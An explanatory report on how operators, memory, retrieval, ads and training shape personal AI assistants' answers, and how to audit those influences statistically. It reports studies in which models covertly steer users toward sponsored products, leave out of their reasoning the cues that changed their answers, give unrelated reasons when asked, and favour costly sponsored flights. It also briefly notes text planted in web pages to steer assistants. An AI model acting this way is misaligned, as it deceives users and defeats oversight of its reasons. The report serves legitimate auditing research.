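# Auditing and correcting hidden influences on personal AI assistants

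## Where influence enters an assistant's answer

A personal AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers one person's questions in ordinary language and often keeps information about that person between conversations. It uses a language model, a very large statistical model of text that produces an answer one fragment of a word at a time. The company that runs the assistant (its operator) also adds instructions, notes about the user, web pages and product data between the question and the finished answer, and any of these can change the answer. The user normally sees only the question and the answer. Auditing an assistant means working out what changed its answers, and correcting it means undoing a change that somebody has reason to reject.

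OpenAI documents in some detail how a question such as "Which mattress should I buy?" passes through its assistant, ChatGPT. Other assistants have broadly similar parts.

### From the keyboard to the answer

The operator's software first selects the model that will answer, a step called routing. The choice depends largely on the user's subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since October 2026 Plus and Pro subscribers have had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while Free and Go users have had GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also lets the administrator of a company account redirect some requests to a smaller reasoning model. The software can switch models in the middle of a conversation. In a statement reposted by the programmer Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics may go to a different model, and that ChatGPT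 names the active model when the user asks.

It is less clear how far a user can rely on the displayed model name. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the label on a message read "5.6 Sol" while a data field behind it named a smaller model. A reply on behalf of OpenAI's team said that account activity can temporarily limit access to some models, but gave no details of the checks. The complaint is not a measurement, but other users have no good way to settle it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), which put shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, found that ChatGPT does not display a model name to logged-out users. When the researchers asked ChatGPT which model it was, it named GPT-5.6 Luna, but they could not verify the answer.

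The software then places the mattress question inside a longer text. That text includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user usually never sees. In January 2026 OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model's default tone more conversational. If a retailer builds a shopping assistant on another company's model, several system prompts may be stacked together. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) points out that each organisation involved can see only the prompt it wrote.

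The same text may include memory, which is information about the user that the assistant keeps from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. If this person once mentioned back pain or a tight budget, that detail may now accompany the mattress question. Users have more control here than at any other layer. They can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete entries or turn memory off. A list under the answer may also show which items contributed, but OpenAI says it "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Some techniques are even harder to inspect. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, describe user modelling, in which other AI models compress a person's behaviour into a long string of numbers that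 no one can easily read.

A shopping question will often trigger a web search. In this step, called retrieval, the software fetches pages while answering and adds their text to the model's input. The operator chooses how the search ranks pages, but other people write them, and some plant text there to steer assistants. Commercial agreements also influence retrieval. OpenAI has deals for live access to Reddit's data and for content from the publisher Axel Springer, and retailers such as Wayfair and The Home Depot have connected their catalogues to OpenAI so their products can appear in ChatGPT. Memory can affect retrieval too, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to write the search query. A note about back pain, for example, could change which pages the search returns.

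The user sees a small part of this material. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent product questions through OpenAI's API, the connection software developers use, each search returned about 37 pages on average and each answer cited about three, all from the pages returned. The data don't show whether the other 34 or so affected the answer.

All of this text reaches a model that training has already shaped. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts a very large collection of text well. In later training, people or other AI models compare or score answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The developer controls both stages, although it did not write most of the text, and the user can inspect neither stage. This training affects shopping advice. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that the factors behind the choice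 of products include answers the model generates before it considers any new search results. A mattress brand that many web pages praised some years ago may therefore start with an advantage.

Even models with the same name can be trained differently. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company tuned that model for everyday chat in August but did not change the version of the same name in its work and coding tools. It also trained the model to respond differently to users it believes are under 18.

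People on ChatGPT's Free or Go plan may see a labelled advertisement below the answer. OpenAI's system picks it using the current chat and, in some cases, memory. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements do not influence the answers. Outsiders can partly test this claim about the layers above.

### Influence as a difference between distributions

If the person deletes the note about back pain, asks again and gets a different mattress recommendation, the note may have caused the difference, but two answers are not enough to establish that.

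An assistant can answer the same question differently each time because of how its model generates text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely fragments. Setting the temperature to zero should remove chance, but in practice some variation remains, which *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) attributes to rounding in the arithmetic, the grouping of requests into batches and differences in hardware. Each reply is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible answers.

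An influence is a difference between two such distributions. Call whatever might cause it (a memory, a web page, a hidden instruction, a set of training examples) the source. The source has an influence on a question if

P(answer | question, source present) ≠ P(answer | question, source absent).

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The tester samples many answers from each of the two distributions and tests the null hypothesis that the distributions are the same. The framework covers changes to the question, the system prompt and the model itself, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

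Comparing one answer given with the note to one given without it reveals little about the note's influence. Suppose, for illustration, that without the note ChatGPT recommends brand A 50% of the time, brand B 30% and brand C 20%. With the note, A falls to 35%, B rises to 45% and C stays at 20%. That is a substantial influence, worth a good deal of money to the maker of B. Two answers given without the note would name different brands 62% of the time, and one answer from each condition would do so 65% of the time, a difference of only three percentage points.

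Real shopping advice appears to vary at least this much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 product questions from real users to each service three times, logged out and with no conversation history. When they compared pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same question, an average of about 18% of the products recommended in either answer appeared in both, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from those of AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as separate products. Some of the variation may also come from changes in the search results, since the repeats ran a couple of hours apart. A single comparison is still unreliable, because uncontrolled variation in either sampling or search adds noise.

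An assistant's individual answers can vary even when their overall distribution is stable. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) put 250 questions to assistants in February and again in September and compared each brand's overall share of the recommendations. The ranking of brands barely changed (a correlation of 0.994, where 1 would mean an identical order). Sellers and auditors both care about that overall share.

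### Detection, attribution and correction

Detection means establishing that an influence exists, even if its source is unknown. It requires many answers from each of two conditions and a rule for deciding when the difference between the two sets is too large to be due to chance.

To establish which source is responsible for an influence, a tester has to change one thing and hold everything else fixed. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) detected a difference but could not attribute it to a source. They sent identical test questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once through the API and once through the ordinary chat page. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, a gap that chance does not plausibly explain. When they added publicly circulating copies of the hidden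 system prompts to the API, its answers became about as inconsistent as the chat page's, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference either. The team divided a chat product into nine layers and could not observe two of them at all, the machinery that serves requests and the exact version of the model.

Several sources can also influence an answer in the same direction. If a remembered preference and a retrieved review both favour brand B, removing either one alone may change nothing, and a tester who removes them in turn would wrongly clear both. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current audits are poorly suited to catching such combined effects because they mostly examine either the bare model or the finished product. Testing for an influence from training requires comparing two models. *Automatically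 Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives a base model and a modified version the same prompts and tests for systematic differences. A developer can usually supply both versions, but an outsider often cannot.

Correcting an influence means removing it or cancelling its effect. This requires control over the source or something between the source and the answer. A user can delete a memory, for example, but only the operator can rewrite its system prompt. The assistant must then be tested again, because a source can remain after it appears to have been removed. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. An operator can sometimes counteract an influence without finding its source.

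### The standard of comparison

These influences aren't necessarily bad. A person with back pain may be glad that the assistant remembered it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for goofy dog costumes after saying that they dislike clowns. ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes, though OpenAI admits that the user might have been open to them. A test can show that the remark about clowns changed the list, but whether it should have depends on what the auditor compares the list with.

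One candidate standard is the answer the assistant would give without the source. It is the easiest standard to measure because the definition of influence already uses that answer as the comparison, and it suits cases where the source should not have been there at all, such as a hidden payment. It is too strict as a general rule because it counts all personalization as a fault. The answer without the source is also not neutral, since removing the memory, for example, still leaves the influence of the training, the system prompt and the search ranking.

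Another is the answer the user would endorse on reflection, knowing what the source was and what it did. This probably comes closest to what people care about, and it distinguishes the back-pain note from a concealed sales instruction. But it is hard to determine, because an auditor has to ask users, who often do not notice when an assistant steers them, and earlier answers may have influenced even their considered view.

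The auditor might instead require the assistant to give the same answer to everyone, or to everyone with the same relevant needs. This is the natural standard when the concern is discrimination, for example if the assistant showed more expensive mattresses to people it thought were rich. Requiring the same answer for everyone forbids useful tailoring, and OpenAI's deliberately different treatment of teenagers would violate it. If the standard covers only people with the same relevant needs, someone must decide which needs are relevant.

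The choice of standard can decide whether an answer passes. If the note about back pain leads ChatGPT to recommend a firmer mattress, the answer fails the first standard and very likely passes the second, while its result on the third depends on whether back pain counts as a relevant need. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe a well-known dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both used the same data but disagreed about what fairness required.

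### Levels of access

What an auditor can establish also depends on how much of the system is open to them. The usual vocabulary follows Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
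- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal activations (the values it computes while answering).
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, logs and internal documents.

Terms for levels of access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has a deployed product's logs, system prompts and retrieval stores but not the model's weights. Under the definitions above, most of what this investigator has counts as outside-the-box. It may be more useful than the weights for the mattress question, because a remembered back complaint or a sales instruction would appear there in plain words and would not appear in the weights at all.

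Academic researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users generally have only black-box access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that deeper access for third parties is still very limited and depends on the developer's discretion. Black-box access to the API is also no substitute for access to the product that people use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put questions to ChatGPT's web page and sent each one to the API as soon as they had captured the web answer. The two sets of cited websites overlapped by only 12% on average.

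## Why users and the assistant's own explanations miss the source

Users might detect a hidden influence by comparing their assistant's answers with what they wanted from it, or by asking the assistant why it answered as it did. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly by planting an influence and then checking whether the user notices it or the model mentions it.

### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments, registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly chose a fifth of the titles to be "sponsored", so readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored title about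 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles at the top. The others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models: two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three American (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2). In one group, the assistant listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally. In three other groups, it had instructions to persuade people to choose them. One of these three groups also got a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label, and in another the assistant was also told to hide its intent.

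| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored titles first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
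| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. Most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the researchers found no significant differences between the five models.

Much of the persuasion seems to have been talking down the unsponsored books. Under plain persuasion, the assistants wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored title than on an unsponsored one. They attached caveats to unsponsored titles or dismissed them in a flat sentence. These two habits were better predictors of users choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise, but this is only a correlation because the assistants chose their own tactics in each conversation.

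This may explain why the label had so little effect. A "Sponsored" tag marks the promoted book, but nothing marks the lukewarm description that leads a reader to reject a different one. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Labels could still help somewhat, since the standard errors are compatible with a true fall of up to about 12 points, and the labelled and unlabelled groups took part at least two weeks apart.

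Detection accuracy in the table is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero, which explains most of the low averages. Under plain persuasion, only 22.3% of participants said they noticed any steering, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the assistant concealed its intent, 14.6% said they noticed steering.

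Even a participant with a full list of the sponsored titles could not have worked out whether sponsorship decided their own choice. When the assistant listed those titles first without trying to persuade, 26.8% of people chose one. If persuasion discouraged nobody from choosing a sponsored book, then about 56% of those who chose one under persuasion did so because of it. The rest would have chosen one anyway, and a single conversation does not show which group a person belongs to.

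After choosing, participants could swap the book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and the sponsored titles, and let everyone decide again. The share keeping the book fell slightly, and Salvi and colleagues take the small size of the drop as a sign that the models had produced genuine conviction. But this is a weak test of what users would endorse on reflection, because most people in every condition had already preferred a dollar to the book and so had little invested in the choice. Keeping a book also doesn't show that the person would have preferred it to the other titles under neutral advice.

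The study's main limitation is that the models were instructed to persuade, so it shows what an assistant can do when its operator wants sales, not how often commercial assistants do this. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The choices were also low-stakes, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas someone carefully choosing a mattress would probably check other sources. On the other hand, a real advertiser would match products to people's tastes, which could make the effect larger.

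In an earlier experiment on more everyday requests, such as meal plans and cover letters, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024, *GenAI Advertising*) gave 179 people a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. In some conditions, the chatbot worked product mentions into its replies. Of the 58 people whose replies carried a "Sponsored" link, about half said they had not noticed it. Depending on the advertising condition, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant, whose story came back with Marvel in it, thought the mention was just relevant. Each condition had only about 30 people and the models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that some people saw the product mentions without recognising them as advertising.

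Tang and Shin (2026), two members of the team, later advised users in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* to be more suspicious of unfamiliar brands than of famous ones, since famous brands are common in training data. This is sensible, but it doesn't help users tell a paid mention of a famous brand from one that training produced.

### Influence without a sales instruction

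An assistant can also shift opinions when no one has told it to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or a default, liberal or conservative version by GPT-4o, all factually accurate. They then answered questions about strikes and school curricula, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

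Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default GPT-4o text averaged 3.57. The gap is 0.14 standard deviations, or 14% of the typical spread between people. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the GPT-4o text would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Readers of the deliberately liberal text averaged 3.67, and readers of the conservative one averaged 3.36.

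The evidence for the unintended effect is fairly thin. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text had no significant effect in any group. Wikipedia also has its own framing, so the tenth of a point is the difference between two accounts, not the difference from a neutral one. In Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell says that the events were unfamiliar to most people and that well-known ones would probably have shown no effect. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), he says that such effects could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but the experiment measured opinions only once, just after reading.

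Writing with an assistant appears to influence people more than reading its text does. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

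Several of the same researchers published a further study in *Science Advances* in March 2026, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests. Those given suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Showing people the same arguments as a list before they wrote had a weaker effect. The shift reportedly appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, though Williams-Ceci makes the weaker claim that attitudes shifted "even including" these people.

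The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Their opinions also moved towards the AI's suggestions, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

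The researchers built this slant in on purpose, so the half point is an estimate of what a strong bias can do. An accidental slant from training would usually be weaker. Still, the result on warnings suggests that disclosing an influence may not correct it, because people who knew about the bias apparently could not remove its effect on their own opinions.

### Asking the assistant what changed its answer

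In Tang and colleagues' experiment, very few people clicked on the "Sponsored" link. Many more asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. But the chatbot has only some of the information it would need to answer truthfully. It could in principle quote the system prompt, the notes from memory and the retrieved pages, because they are in its input. Its input contains no record of the pages that the search left out or the training examples that made it prefer one brand.

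For material that is in the input, researchers can check directly whether a model reports what moved it. The usual method works on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The tester first puts a multiple-choice question to the model and records its answer. The tester then repeats the question with a cue that points to a wrong option, for example a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the tester counts the cue as having influenced it, and looks in the written reasoning for any acknowledgement of the professor. The result is a rate:

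acknowledgement rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all influenced answers).

Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 and found low rates of acknowledging the cue, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models with publicly downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The models switched to the answer the cue suggested in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the cue.

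DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier test and 74.8% in this one, but the difference does not show rapid progress since 2025. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the criterion for acknowledgement was broader and that the model may have changed. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. The test also compares one answer given with the cue to one given without it, and some answers would have switched by chance. It counts such a switch as an unacknowledged influence if the reasoning omits the cue, which somewhat understates how often the models acknowledge cues that did influence them.

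Comparisons within the study are more informative than the absolute rates. The models acknowledged a cue presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a statement that they had picked a certain option in a previous conversation only 35.5% of the time. The second cue is the one most like an assistant's memory. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, found a sharper split in DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, where it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this carries over to personal assistants, influences that look useful and ordinary would be the least likely to appear in the reasoning.

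Users mostly read the final answer, where acknowledgements of the cue are much rarer than in the reasoning. A rough keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but answers to multiple-choice questions may often be too short to mention the cue. In either case, the user learns nothing about it. Longer answers do not necessarily help, since few answers in a study of drug advertisements mentioned the ad.

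Asking an assistant why it gave an answer doesn't reliably reveal what influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason for leaving out an obvious item into the private reasoning of three open models. One model, for example, then omitted Einstein from a list of great scientists. When asked why, the models mostly gave plausible but unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. They disclosed the real reason more often when it sounded respectable. The study left out closed models because their raw reasoning is not public, so users of those models can't read it either.

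All of these tests use artificial cues. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, examined seven models' decisions on job applicants, loans and university admissions for influences that nobody had planted. They varied one detail of an application at a time and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model gave that detail as a reason. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the loan, but said good credit outweighed the same debts when it approved it. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

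Most of the hidden effects in the study were about this size, 3 to 5 points. The search excluded many other candidate factors because the models cited them. But a reader of either loan decision would have found a complete and sensible financial argument, with no sign that religion had played a part.

### What explanations can still predict

These failures don't make explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgments, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then acted as observers. Each observer had to predict the judgment on a similar case, once knowing only the original answer and once with the explanation as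 well. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, all 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to about 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

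Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

An explanation can do well on this test and badly on the hint test. For example, a model may say it recommends firm mattresses for people with bad backs. That rule may be accurate and predict many of its other recommendations, yet omit a sponsor's instruction that decided between two firm mattresses. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the features that varied were all visible in the question, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations reveal a hidden instruction or a forgotten memory.

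It makes sense to treat an explanation as a lead when tracing an influence. If ChatGPT's stated reason for choosing a firm mattress is the user's back pain, the user can delete that note, ask the question again several times and see whether the recommendation changes. The lead may be wrong, since models' explanations of their own personalization can also be inaccurate, but checking it takes only a few minutes. An explanation that doesn't mention an advertiser is much less useful, because the models in these experiments often left out what had changed their answer.

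## Testing one suspected source at a time

A user who suspects that an advertisement changed an assistant's answer doesn't have to rely on the assistant's own account. If the user can add and remove the advertisement, they can ask the same question many times in each condition and compare the answers. This is a paired test, and it works for any source that a tester can name and control. The steps are:

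1. Name the suspected source and decide what will count as a changed answer.
2. Hold everything else fixed, including the model, the system prompt, the memory, the search results and the wording of the question.
3. Collect many answers with the source and many without it, in random order.
4. Code each answer, for example as 1 if it recommends the advertised brand and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Compare the two rates and work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.
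6. Apply a stricter threshold if the study makes many such comparisons.

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues ran a test of this kind on drug advertising, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in November 2026. They gave clinical cases to 12 models from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The team presented each case either alone or just after a clearly labelled advertisement for a real drug (HealthDay, 2026). The advertisements described the drug but contained no instruction to recommend it (Inc. Russia). The team collected 258,559 answers across four experiments and 33 scenarios.

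HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that when the models had to choose one of four named drugs, they picked the advertised one 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35.0% without it. In four combinations of model and scenario, the rate rose from zero to 100%. But the advertisements did not clearly make the models more likely to choose inferior drugs or endorse supplements. The effect seems to have been largely limited to cases where several drugs were reasonable, so a doctor who reviewed the answers one at a time would find little wrong with them.

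When models chose the advertised drug in free-form answers, they mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. Answers that chose the drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence, because an answer that recommends a drug will list more of its benefits whether or not the model saw an advertisement.

### Holding everything else fixed

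A tester who doesn't choose in advance which outcome to compare can be misled, because checking brands, prices, tone and length until something differs will usually turn up a difference, even if the suspected source has no effect.

Holding everything else fixed is harder, because an operator may update the model or the search index during the test. A tester who collects all the answers with the advertisement on Monday and all the answers without it on Friday may be measuring the effect of the update. Switching randomly between the two conditions over the same period largely solves this. Each question also needs a fresh conversation with memory turned off, or earlier answers may affect later ones.

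It is easy to neglect the baseline, which is the condition without the source. A tester who skipped it and compared 47.6% with the 25% expected from random guessing among four drugs would put the advertisement's effect at almost 23 points, when it was really 12.6. Models often favour some options even when nobody has paid for them. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models more than 2,000 questions on 10 topics, with no sponsors involved. The Gemini and GPT models markedly favoured American brands and places, whichever type of consumer the question suggested.

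Removing an advertisement also removes a paragraph about the drug. A neutral encyclopedia entry in the same position might have influenced the models too, so comparing cases with and without an advertisement can't separate the effect of the advertising from the effect of mentioning the drug. A third condition with a neutral text of about the same length could separate them. If the neutral text influenced the models just as much, labelling advertisements more clearly would probably not help much, because the models would be reacting to any mention of the drug.

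### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers depends mostly on the size of the gap. Let p₁ be the rate with the source and p₀ the rate without it. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

answers. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With the rates from the drug study rounded to 48% and 35%, this is 7.84 × 0.477 / 0.0169, or about 220 answers per condition. The unrounded rates give about 235.

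Small influences take many more answers to detect because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. In an earlier version of the drug study, the shift towards the advertised drug was 29.8 points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's, according to Inc. Russia. If all started from 35%, a tester would need about 40 answers per condition for a Google model, a little over 300 for OpenAI and about 9,000 for Anthropic. Someone who asked the Anthropic model 220 questions in each condition would probably detect nothing, and would be wrong to report that advertising had no influence.

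The formula treats the answers as independent draws for a single question. Collecting more answers to that question makes the estimate for it more precise but provides no information about other questions. The 258,559 answers in the drug study measure the average effect over its 33 scenarios very precisely, but how well the result applies to other medical questions depends on the scenarios and how the researchers chose them.

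### Whether the advertisement caused one particular answer

Suppose a patient gets an answer that names the advertised drug, and later learns that the advertisement was in the model's input. The patient would want to know whether the model would have named a different drug without the advertisement, but the study's answer to that question is surprisingly weak.

Imagine 100 occasions like this one. With the advertisement, the models name the drug on 48 of them, and without it they name the drug on 35. At most 35 of the 48 answers would have named the drug anyway, so the advertisement made the difference in at least 13. The chance that it made the difference in this patient's answer is therefore at least

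(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.48 − 0.35) / 0.48 ≈ 27%.

This is only a lower limit. The same two rates would appear if the advertisement stopped the models from naming the drug on all 35 occasions when they would otherwise have done so, and caused them to name it on 48 others. It would then have caused all 48 answers. Nobody can observe the same occasion both with and without the advertisement, so the rates are compatible with any figure from 27% to 100%.

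The figure is exactly 27% if advertisements never make a model avoid a drug it would otherwise have chosen. That assumption may be roughly true here, but the rates don't establish it, and a model that has learned to distrust advertising might sometimes avoid the promoted drug. The same assumption underlies the estimate that persuasion decided about 56% of the sponsored book choices in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

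The calculation also assumes that the conditions differ only in the advertisement, which the experiment was designed to ensure. It further assumes that the patient's answer is typical of the study's mix of models and cases, and the result depends heavily on that mix. In the four combinations where the rate rose from zero to 100%, the advertisement was responsible for every answer that named the drug. For a model that moved from 35% to 37%, the advertisement may have been responsible for as few as about 5% of the answers that named it. Someone investigating a particular answer should therefore test the model that gave it, with the same case, rather than rely on an average.

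More data would not narrow the range of 27% to 100%. With 10,000 answers in each condition, a tester would know the 13-point difference to within about 1.4 points and would have no reasonable doubt that the influence exists, but the lower limit would still be about 27%. The experiment measures how often models name the drug in each condition, while the answer to the patient's question depends on how often a model would name it in both conditions on the same occasion.

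Asking again without the advertisement is also inconclusive, because the answer may change by chance. In an average case, the assistant would name a different drug 52% of the time even with the advertisement left in place. A developer could in principle replay the original answer with the same random numbers, but removing the advertisement changes the probabilities from the first word onwards, and there is no uniquely correct way to match the two runs.

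### A sponsored flight at twice the price

An operator can influence an assistant more directly by writing the sponsor's interests into the system prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. The models had to suggest one of two flights from New York to Mumbai, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one costing $500 to $699. The system prompt included a fairly mild request to favour three sponsoring airlines. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not distort the result.

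Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer ones, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Operators have since moved to newer models, which may behave differently.

Grok chose the sponsored flight 83% of the time, but the system prompt in every trial included an instruction to favour the sponsors, so this figure doesn't measure how much the instruction changed Grok's choice. The other flight cost about half as much and had a similar schedule, so Grok would probably have rarely chosen the sponsored one without the instruction, and most of the 83 percentage points are probably the instruction's effect. A modest number of trials without the instruction would have been enough to check this.

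Wu and colleagues also found that models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged customers 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for disadvantaged ones. But the customers differed in their reasons for flying as well as their wealth. The privileged customers wanted to fly to a concert or on holiday, while the disadvantaged ones had a family emergency or an urgent problem at home. A model might reasonably treat those trips differently even if both customers earned the same.

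A follow-up experiment gave the models figures for the customer's wealth and the operator's commission. The researchers fitted the results with a formula that amounts to

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / customer's wealth) + γ × (commission in dollars).

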